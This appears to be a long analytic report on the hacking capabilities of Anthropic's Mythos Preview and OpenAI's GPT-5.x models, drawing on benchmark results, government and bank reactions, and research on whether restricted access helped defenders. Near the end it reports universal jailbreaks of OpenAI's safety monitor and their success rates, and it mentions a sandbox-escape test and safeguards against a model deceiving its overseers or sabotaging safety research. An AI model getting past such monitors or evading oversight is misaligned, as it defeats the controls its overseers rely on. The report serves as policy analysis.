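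Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox 147 browser but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this into a formal test, with 50 groups of crashes as starting points and five attempts at each, and reported that Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models. The conditions were artificial because the test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains a successful attack, and other defences.

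Almost every success in the Firefox test also relied on the same two bugs, so the 250 attempts were much weaker evidence than 250 successes on different flaws would have been. Anthropic reported this and reran the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. This is a real improvement, but a reader who saw only the headline chart could easily have overestimated it.

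Nearly all of the "thousands" of findings were undisclosed, and outsiders could check hardly any of those. Artificial Intelligence Pulse reports that developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws by the time of the announcement. Anthropic had a good reason to keep the rest secret, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

For some of the flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a tiny change to the document produces a different code. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Until then, the hash is evidence only that some document existed, not that the flaw is real or serious, or that the model found it.

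### AISI's simulated attacks

UK AISI tested the model directly, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. The simpler is a capture-the-flag challenge, where a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. On the easier levels, it performed about as well as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

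The gap was clearer on a "range", a simulated network that a model has to attack in many linked steps. AISI's corporate range has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, AISI reported in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A second range simulates a network with industrial control systems.

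| Model | 32-step corporate range | Industrial range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not completed; 16 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, tested in April | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI staff had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network, so the test did not measure whether it could break in. The range had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and setting off alerts carried no penalty.

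Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If two equally capable models had ten attempts each and nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on the industrial range, where every earlier model had failed, is better evidence that it had improved.

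The tests may also understate what the model can do. AISI allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still rising at that limit. In February, AISI had estimated from a separate set of shorter tasks that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, though each would take an expert eight hours or more, so the set was too short to show where it would start to fail.

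Anthropic reported similar results from outside testers it did not name. It also reported their less favorable findings, that the model failed on an industrial cyber range and that, in a harder test, it found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

The main public evidence from a government on Mythos Preview still comes from AISI. CAISI, its American counterpart, does not appear to have published its own evaluation of the model, but it has evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 real flaws in a browser engine, and that it outperformed the best earlier open-weight model. That result is useful for judging how fast such skills are spreading.

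### GPT-5.5 and the same range

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model performed about as well as Mythos Preview on the corporate range and on expert capture-the-flag challenges. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, but AISI's May report gave 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. On the capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The Decoder described this as slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, although AISI had reported 73% for Mythos in April.

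GPT-5.5 was more widely available than Mythos. Willison (2026) pointed out on the day of AISI's report that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Schneier (2026) made the same comparison two weeks later in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. If the models were equally dangerous, either Anthropic was too cautious in restricting Mythos or OpenAI was not cautious enough in releasing GPT-5.5.

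Part of the answer is that people were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first. The Glasswing partners had a stronger version, according to The Decoder, and that version later completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts.

The corporate range also measures something different from Anthropic's main worry, which was attacks on new flaws in software that people had already checked thoroughly. A model can get through the range by using known weaknesses well. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, into one index. The partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing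 exploits. It does seem to be better, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the intervals overlap and some scores come from the developers' own reports.

Differences in safeguards could also justify releasing equally capable models differently. Anthropic said it did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos Preview, while OpenAI evidently judged that it could release GPT-5.5. AISI's range tests what a model can do when directed to attack, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for that release.

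Timing probably mattered too. According to The Decoder, AISI saw both models' hacking skills as a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and working independently. If so, any leading developer would soon have them. Anthropic could give defenders some time in April because it was first. By the end of the month, OpenAI could have given them much less by withholding GPT-5.5. No outside body says what access should follow from a given test score, so each company decided for itself.

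The difference in tone continued in June, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and that its release attracted far less attention. A gap of 1.8 points on a nearly saturated test is too small to show which model is more dangerous. But the similar scores and unequal attention suggest that alarm about a release is a poor guide to the model's capability.

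### Was the warning marketing?

Sceptics gave several reasons for saying that Anthropic had exaggerated. One was that the tests were too easy. AISI's networks had nobody defending them, and the Firefox test removed the sandbox. AISI and Anthropic had both said so, and the objection is fair against anyone who claimed that the model could break into a well-run bank. It is weaker against the claim that the model is dangerous, because a criminal can choose a weakly defended target. There is also evidence from ExploitBench, which keeps standard defences switched on and which Epoch AI lists among the tests where Mythos Preview improved most.

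Anthropic also chose which three flaws to describe, and readers naturally remember a bug that survived for 27 years. Some selection was hard to avoid, because Anthropic could describe only flaws that somebody had already fixed. Results on software that Anthropic didn't pick for its showcase are a better check. The code library curl is one of the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners on it before. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

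The result from curl, a single well-checked library, can't show how well the model finds flaws in average software, where more remain. But it fits Epoch AI's wider finding that earlier models were already very good at discovery. High and critical flaws reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, but Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, and the public evidence is strong for exploiting but much weaker for finding.

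AISLE, a security start-up, reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased when shown the relevant code. But choosing which code to examine is a large part of finding a flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A small model that always recognises the flaw, but also flags 1% of the other functions, would produce about 100 false alarms along with the one real warning. A test that shows the model only the flawed function would miss those false alarms. Mythos Preview can often test a suspected flaw by building a working exploit, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why it raises fewer false alarms.

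AISLE's supporters can answer that ordinary software could do the sorting. Schneier cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more scaffolding (more prompting and support from its user). If that is true in general, Mythos Preview is less special than Anthropic suggested. But attackers could then do the same thing with models that nobody can withdraw, which is still a reason for concern.

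Security companies had something to gain on either side of this dispute. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing partners, and they sell protection, which customers want more of when they hear about a frightening new threat. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. XBOW, another security company with access, published favourable comparisons from its own private test, but Epoch AI could not confirm the details. AISLE has the opposite interest, because if small models are good enough, the value lies in the system around them, which a security start-up can sell. These interests don't prove that the companies were wrong. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and isn't a security vendor, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said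 the model had found no entirely new classes of flaw.

The accusation that Anthropic's warning doubled as an advertisement was the hardest to test. Anthropic included the price of access in the announcement. The $100 million in credits it offered probably cost it less than that, because they were for its own product and were valued at list price. The credits also introduced the model to some of the largest technology companies in the world.

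Zvi defended Anthropic in *Claude Mythos*, contrasting the case with GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back out of a general fear. He argued that releasing Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would give attackers zero-days for essentially all software. That claim went further than the public evidence, since outsiders could inspect few of the findings. But he was right that Anthropic had much more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Anthropic could point to real flaws that maintainers had fixed, and AISI could run the model and publish its findings, including the failures. Anthropic also gave up sales to the general public, though nobody outside the company knows how much that cost.

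The sceptics' charge of marketing is therefore a weak explanation of the whole announcement, because marketing can't account for a working exploit or AISI's results. It could still have influenced the claims outsiders couldn't check, such as the count of "thousands" and the suggestion that the model's ability to find vulnerabilities had improved as dramatically as its ability to exploit them.

Anthropic later sold wider access to capabilities it had restricted, which is consistent with both giving defenders a head start and planning to sell the capabilities all along. In August, it added Mythos 5 to its own security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). On 6 October, it opened three tiers of access to its most capable models for qualifying security professionals,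 with fewer automatic blocks than ordinary users face.

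## Claude Mythos Preview: how governments, markets and defenders responded

American officials reacted to Mythos Preview before most outsiders could check Anthropic's claims. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several large US banks to the Treasury to discuss AI-driven hacking. UK AISI published its test results six days later.

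### A meeting at the Treasury

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later, citing anonymous sources. They said Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. The two officials called in the CEOs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the only bank among Anthropic's launch partners, could not attend. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, so the summons was a little less dramatic than it sounded.

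Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), he said that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers.

Mythos clearly prompted the meeting, but the public announcement may not have. Anthropic said it had discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials before the release, so a meeting on the day of the release may well have been a response to those talks. The publicity is more likely to have prompted later responses, such as the Bank of Canada's meeting with Canada's major banks on 10 April.

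Hassett also told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Of the early official statements, this one tied a model's release most directly to the government's judgement. It doesn't quite match Anthropic's own account, which says the company decided to restrict the model because its safeguards weren't good enough. Both accounts could be partly true. But Hassett named no deadline and no test for the model to pass, so he was describing something closer to an informal understanding than a release policy.

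### The Bank of England

Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, gave the most quoted reaction. He said in New York on 14 April that Anthropic may have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He thought the news had come out "last Friday", but Anthropic made its announcement on a Tuesday, and Friday was the day Bloomberg reported the Treasury meeting. Bailey may have misremembered, but central bankers could well have been reacting to one another's alarm as much as to Anthropic's evidence.

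Some of the Bank of England's work reported alongside Mythos had little to do with it. On 16 April, The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) described a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor. Her letter covered tests for "herding", where many AI trading programs sell at once and deepen a market fall, a danger that doesn't depend on whether a model can hack. Breeden also wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber tests of the financial sector, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. Those scenarios are closer to what Anthropic had warned about, though the Bank might have planned them anyway.

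Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that an industry group convened by the Bank met on 22 April to discuss Mythos and concluded that British finance was "prepared". The authorities sounded less comfortable in a joint statement, which Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) dates to 15 May. The Bank, the Treasury and the financial regulator, the FCA, warned that current AI models could already do more than a skilled hacker, faster and at lower cost. They told firms to fix flaws faster and in larger numbers, check their suppliers' software, and budget for replacing systems that no longer receive updates. But they did not mention Mythos, and they added that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations".

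In April and May the British authorities had mostly told banks to protect themselves, but by August Bailey was also asking governments to take an interest in how developers release models. He wrote to the G20 governments as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, and said that supporting "safe and responsible model release" worldwide should be a priority. Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) quotes the letter, which is not binding.

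### German banks and the demand for access

In Germany, the debate soon shifted from how dangerous the model was to who could use it. Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reports that the German Banking Association first consulted its members' security experts, the finance ministry and other authorities. The association's head, Christian Sewing, who also runs Deutsche Bank, said on 20 April that Mythos was no cause for panic but something to consider in daily risk management. The association set up a working group to advise smaller banks in particular (Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026)).

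Sewing also said that everyone was trying to get access, but that limiting it was right for now. FStech's *Deutsche Bank chief downplays fears over Anthropic's Mythos* reported that JPMorgan was then the only bank Anthropic had publicly confirmed as a user, and that senior European bankers and regulators knew of no European institution that had the model.

German officials objected to this. Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, said on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). A week later the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, told Reinhard Becker of Reuters that European banks needed the model to protect themselves, and urged EU authorities to request it from Anthropic or the Trump administration.

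Banks can benefit from Glasswing without joining it. UBS, for instance, kept in close contact with technology partners that were testing the model, according to S&P Global. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every bank that installs the update is safer. But banks also run a lot of their own old software, which no partner has any reason to examine, so Theurer had a point. Retail Banker International reported that Anthropic planned to offer the model to European and British banks. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but did not name them.

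### Share prices and the March leak

The announcement's effect is hard to measure from share prices because news of Mythos leaked in March, about two weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Investors may have reacted to the leak, so a price change measured from 7 April could miss most of the effect. Other news was also moving markets that spring, and in his speech about Mythos, Bailey mentioned events in the Gulf as another recent shock. A useful estimate would start before the leak and compare the companies most exposed to Mythos with similar companies that were less exposed.

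### Did access help defenders?

Vulnerability records offer better evidence than share prices. A disclosed software flaw normally goes into a shared international list with the date, the product and often the finder's name. Mosk (2026) used these records in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* to study whether companies with Mythos Preview disclosed more flaws in their own products.

He counted 13 organisations as having access. These were the eleven launch partners (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks), Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join at any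 stage, though they did have Chinese AI models.

Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which compares growth rates between groups. If disclosures tripled at the Glasswing firms while rising by half at the Chinese ones, the Glasswing firms' disclosures would have doubled relative to the Chinese firms'. Comparing growth rates removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as size. The table gives his main estimates as percentages, with intervals calculated from his standard errors.

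| Comparison | Period | Relative change in disclosures | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese firms | Oct 2025 to Sep 2026 | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for a separate change from February 2026 | Oct 2025 to Sep 2026 | +63% | +3% to +158% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | Oct 2025 to May 2026 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | Oct 2024 to Sep 2025 | −3% | −21% to +18% |

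The main estimate amounts to about 36 extra disclosures a month at a firm that had averaged 29. Ordinary confidence intervals can be too narrow when so few firms have access, but a method designed for this problem gave a similar range, an increase of about 40% to 240%.

The second estimate is lower because some of the growth may have come from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The Chinese firms couldn't use that model either, but anyone outside the barred countries could buy it. The adjustment could make the estimate too low, since Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos in March.

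The comparison with other large non-Chinese firms is arguably the most relevant, because those firms had heard the same public warning as the partners and could use the same public models. A difference between the two groups is therefore better evidence of what Mythos itself added. The estimate is much smaller, and its ordinary interval is consistent with no effect, although the method for small groups found a significant effect (p = 0.031). The estimate also covers only April and May, because some of the comparison firms may have had Mythos after that. The largest gains relative to the Chinese firms also came later.

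The study's main weakness is that Anthropic did not choose its partners at random. It picked some of the world's largest makers of critical software, which also have large security teams. Such firms might have found more flaws in 2026 with any good AI tool. The pretend launch showed no effect, and the two groups had not detectably diverged in the months before access. Leaving out any one partner made little difference. When Mosk kept only the 27 Chinese technology companies he had identified by name, the estimate fell to about 90%. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but they can't show what the partners would have done in the same months without Mythos.

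Another reason for caution is that the firms' own staff did not find all of the additional flaws. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff before it had access to Mythos and 32 afterwards, which is the most direct sign that the model helped. But flaws reported by outside researchers also tripled, from 18 to 54 a month, and accounted for about 42% of the total increase. According to Mosk, these researchers did not have Mythos. Many were newcomers, and they may have been using other AI models or responding to the attention the subject was getting.

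The extra flaws do not seem to have been trivial, since the number of high-impact ones grew about two and a half times relative to the Chinese firms. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which indicates that the partners were not mainly clearing out old reports. Mosk also found no sign that companies took longer to fix flaws reported by outsiders, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

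That last result covers only flaws that companies had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws within about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 organisations. Many of the rest presumably still needed to be checked or repaired.

Glasswing also affected the market for bug bounties, the payments that companies make to outsiders who report flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had been active in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software stayed in the market after the launch, but they reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese companies. The 57% estimate is imprecise, and part of the fall may be the continuation of a decline that began in 2025. For a typical researcher who had worked mostly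 on Glasswing firms' software, the fall came to about one fewer reported flaw every two years.

### A head start for defenders, and a signal to attackers

An early warning gives defenders time to prepare, but attackers also learn from it that AI can find serious flaws in software people had considered well tested. Patches reveal more, because an attacker can often work out what was wrong by comparing the program before and after an update. Users who haven't installed the update are then at greater risk.

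Mosk found no evidence that the extra disclosures led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. But disclosing more flaws can lower the share without making anyone safer from attack. If a company discloses 500 flaws and attackers use 7, the share is 1.4%. If it then discloses 1,100 and attackers still use 7, the share falls to 0.6%.

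The number of exploited flaws is therefore more informative, and it didn't change detectably. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40% in flaws exploited within three months, relative to the other large non-Chinese firms. The count covers only flaws in the partners' own products, so this comparison would not show whether the announcement encouraged attackers to search software that no Glasswing partner had checked.

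Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, used game theory to work out how long a developer should give defenders sole access. In their model, the developer sets the length of this head start, and then a defender and an attacker race to patch or exploit the same flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or derive one from the patch. Each step has a fixed chance of success every week.

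Their estimated rates show why a head start matters. A step with a 25% weekly chance of success takes four weeks on average. For a single flaw, and leaving out attacks derived from patches, the average times are:

- Attacker with Mythos: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks to a working exploit.
- Defender with Mythos: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks to a shipped patch.
- Attacker with Claude Opus 4.6: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 12 weeks to a working exploit.

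The attacker usually finishes first if both sides get Mythos at the same time, but the defender usually does if only the defender has it. In the full model with two flaws, the best head start for the defender was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start was 12 weeks.

These numbers depend on some strong assumptions:

- The defender can see exactly how close the attacker is to an exploit.
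- The attacker wants only to cause damage and ignores the cost of attacking.
- The contest lasts 48 weeks and involves at most three flaws, and the attacker has only the previous model until the head start ends.
- Every user has installed a patch nine weeks after its release.
- The success rates are estimates by five AI "experts", all of them GPT-5.1 playing different roles, and the cost to the developer of waiting is a number that Landolt and colleagues chose.

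Landolt and colleagues say the model supports a head start in general but not a precise length. The assumption that attackers stay a generation behind looks especially doubtful. A 24-week head start from 7 April would have lasted until 22 September, but by the end of April GPT-5.5 was publicly available and matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's corporate range. GPT-5.5's safeguards presumably stopped some attackers, but Anthropic could control access only to its own model. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work.

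The model also leaves out any public announcement, so a secret head start and a public one produce the same result. It therefore supports restricting access but gives no reason to tell the public. The reason to tell them is that people outside the programme need to install patches quickly and replace old systems. Landolt and colleagues assume a fixed installation rate of about 11% of machines a week, and attacks derived from patches disappear from their model once that rate reaches roughly 45%. A warning that persuaded organisations to update much faster could therefore be very valuable, and the British authorities asked for something like this in May. Mosk's records end when a company issues a fix, so they can't show whether anyone followed that advice.

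### Trust in the warning, the company and the model

In April, the US government believed Anthropic's warning about Mythos without trusting the company. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve took the danger seriously enough to summon the banks to a meeting, while the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was defending the label in court. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed that the meeting was about risk to the financial system, not the administration's disputes with the company.

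Commentators also judged different things. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, doubted the warning. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", but admitted he had not been able to try it. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that security experts disagreed over whether the model was a major break or an expected next step. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, praised the company, saying we were lucky that one so public-spirited had built such a model first. Ingram reported this in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, but expected that hostile developers would probably build one too.

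The German demand for access is evidence about the model, since Nagel and Theurer evidently believed that Mythos was powerful and thought banks should use it on their own systems. Calling the model dangerous did not put off these potential customers and may have made it more attractive to them. We would expect this if warnings help to sell a product, but also if the banks were worried about being attacked.

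These reactions came from officials, bankers and commentators, so they can't show what the wider public thought or whether the warning changed anyone's trust. Polls from before and after April 2026 would not settle the question of trust on their own, because the dispute with the Pentagon and the crisis in the Gulf were in the news at the same time. Researchers could get more convincing evidence by randomly assigning people to read about a model with the developer's warning, with the same warning from an independent evaluator, or with no warning. They could then ask separately whether the model is dangerous, whether the company is honest, whether the government should regulate it, and whether the participants would use it. Separate questions would help because the same person might come away more afraid of the model, more impressed by the company's honesty, and more convinced that the company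 alone should not decide whether to release it.

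## OpenAI's cyber warnings, from a forecast in December 2025 to the release of Astra

OpenAI had published two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical, whereas Anthropic had set none when it restricted Mythos Preview. Over nine months, OpenAI made four statements about how close its models were to these thresholds. In December 2025 it forecast that models would get better at hacking and began planning for each new one to reach High. In February 2026 it treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that a model called Astra was Critical. On 1 September it said Astra was Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model. Outsiders could compare each statement with the published thresholds, and one group used the thresholds to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

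### The forecast of December 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag hacking challenges in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'".

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* noted that OpenAI didn't say when it expected the first High model or what type of model it would be. OpenAI had already predicted in its November system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". The 76% that made the headlines came from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI judged to be below High.

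The scores are also easy to misread. In a later system card, OpenAI explained that it counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. If it scored the earlier models in the same way, and if all the challenges were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 2.6% of its attempts would score 27%, and one that succeeded on 11%, failing about eight times out of nine, would score 75%. The success rate per attempt would still have risen roughly fourfold in three months.

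OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the company issued the warning mainly because models could now work for long periods. This persistence makes brute-force attacks possible, though Matin added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily".

Most of the measures OpenAI announced were not yet in place. It planned to give vetted defenders access to stronger capabilities, set up an advisory council of security experts, and offer some open-source projects free use of Aardvark, its AI tool for finding software flaws. OpenAI gave up little by making the forecast, but security teams got eight weeks' notice, and the access programme was ready when OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

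### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold

That model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating either complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

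OpenAI had described High differently in December, as the ability to write working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to help with complex, stealthy intrusions. That description sounds more demanding, so it is hard to say whether the forecast came true as readers would have understood it at the time.

The classification was precautionary, like those for biology in 2025. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it was the first model to pass a set mark on each of three kinds of test. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High.

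| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known types of web flaw consistently | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Complete attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

The model had not improved on capture-the-flag challenges, the measure OpenAI had used in its forecast. Its gain on CVE-Bench amounted to about one more of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran. Most of the new evidence therefore came from the simulated networks, where a scenario counted as passed if the model succeeded in any of 16 attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that these networks did not represent a hardened target with active defences, and the model failed the scenario that required it to avoid detection tools.

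Outside test results were mixed. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100%, and GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than both at finding and exploiting flaws. It solved none of Irregular's longer attack scenarios. CAISI used the model to find new bugs in real software and found that it was still making progress after tens of hours of work. These results are consistent with "cannot rule out" but are far from showing that the model was High.

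Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post, according to Fortune (2026). Anyone who read only that post would have thought OpenAI had demonstrated the capability.

The label changed how OpenAI released the model. The company trained it to refuse clearly harmful requests and used two automated monitors to check conversations about hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Logged-in users still had the advanced capabilities by default, but those who used them heavily for risky work had to verify their identity.

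These safeguards had gaps. OpenAI's testers found six complete universal jailbreaks of the main monitor in 1,375 hours. UK AISI built one in about ten hours, and it eventually worked on 78% of a set of prohibited requests when AISI could try each request up to 200 times. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 89% of the model responses it was meant to catch, but only 24% of the responses it flagged were in the restricted categories. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because someone who got past the monitor could still lose their account.

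### The Midas Project's complaint

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by failing to follow its own Preparedness Framework. The complaint was about safeguards against the model itself, such as measures to stop it from deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said the framework required these safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

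OpenAI had anticipated the issue in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal use of a High cyber model required such safeguards. It said it had meant that they were needed when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, one of the framework's research categories. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, so it said the safeguards weren't required. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

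OpenAI's reading is a plausible account of what it intended. A model needs more than hacking skill to carry out long-term sabotage, and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI proposes safeguards against misalignment for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High rating. But explaining that intention only on the day of the release does not help much if it differs from the published wording. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

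The evidence about autonomy is also awkward for OpenAI. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. But it wrote in the same system card that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

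OpenAI applied the safeguards for High hacking ability when its tests could not rule out that the model had it, but it did not apply the safeguards for long-range autonomy when its tests could not settle whether the model had that. It monitored how its staff used the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

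The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding on the complaint appears to have become public since. California did sue OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack and under other laws.

The complaint concerned a duty that applied only because OpenAI had declared the model High. That gives companies a reason to delay such declarations or to write vaguer duties. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

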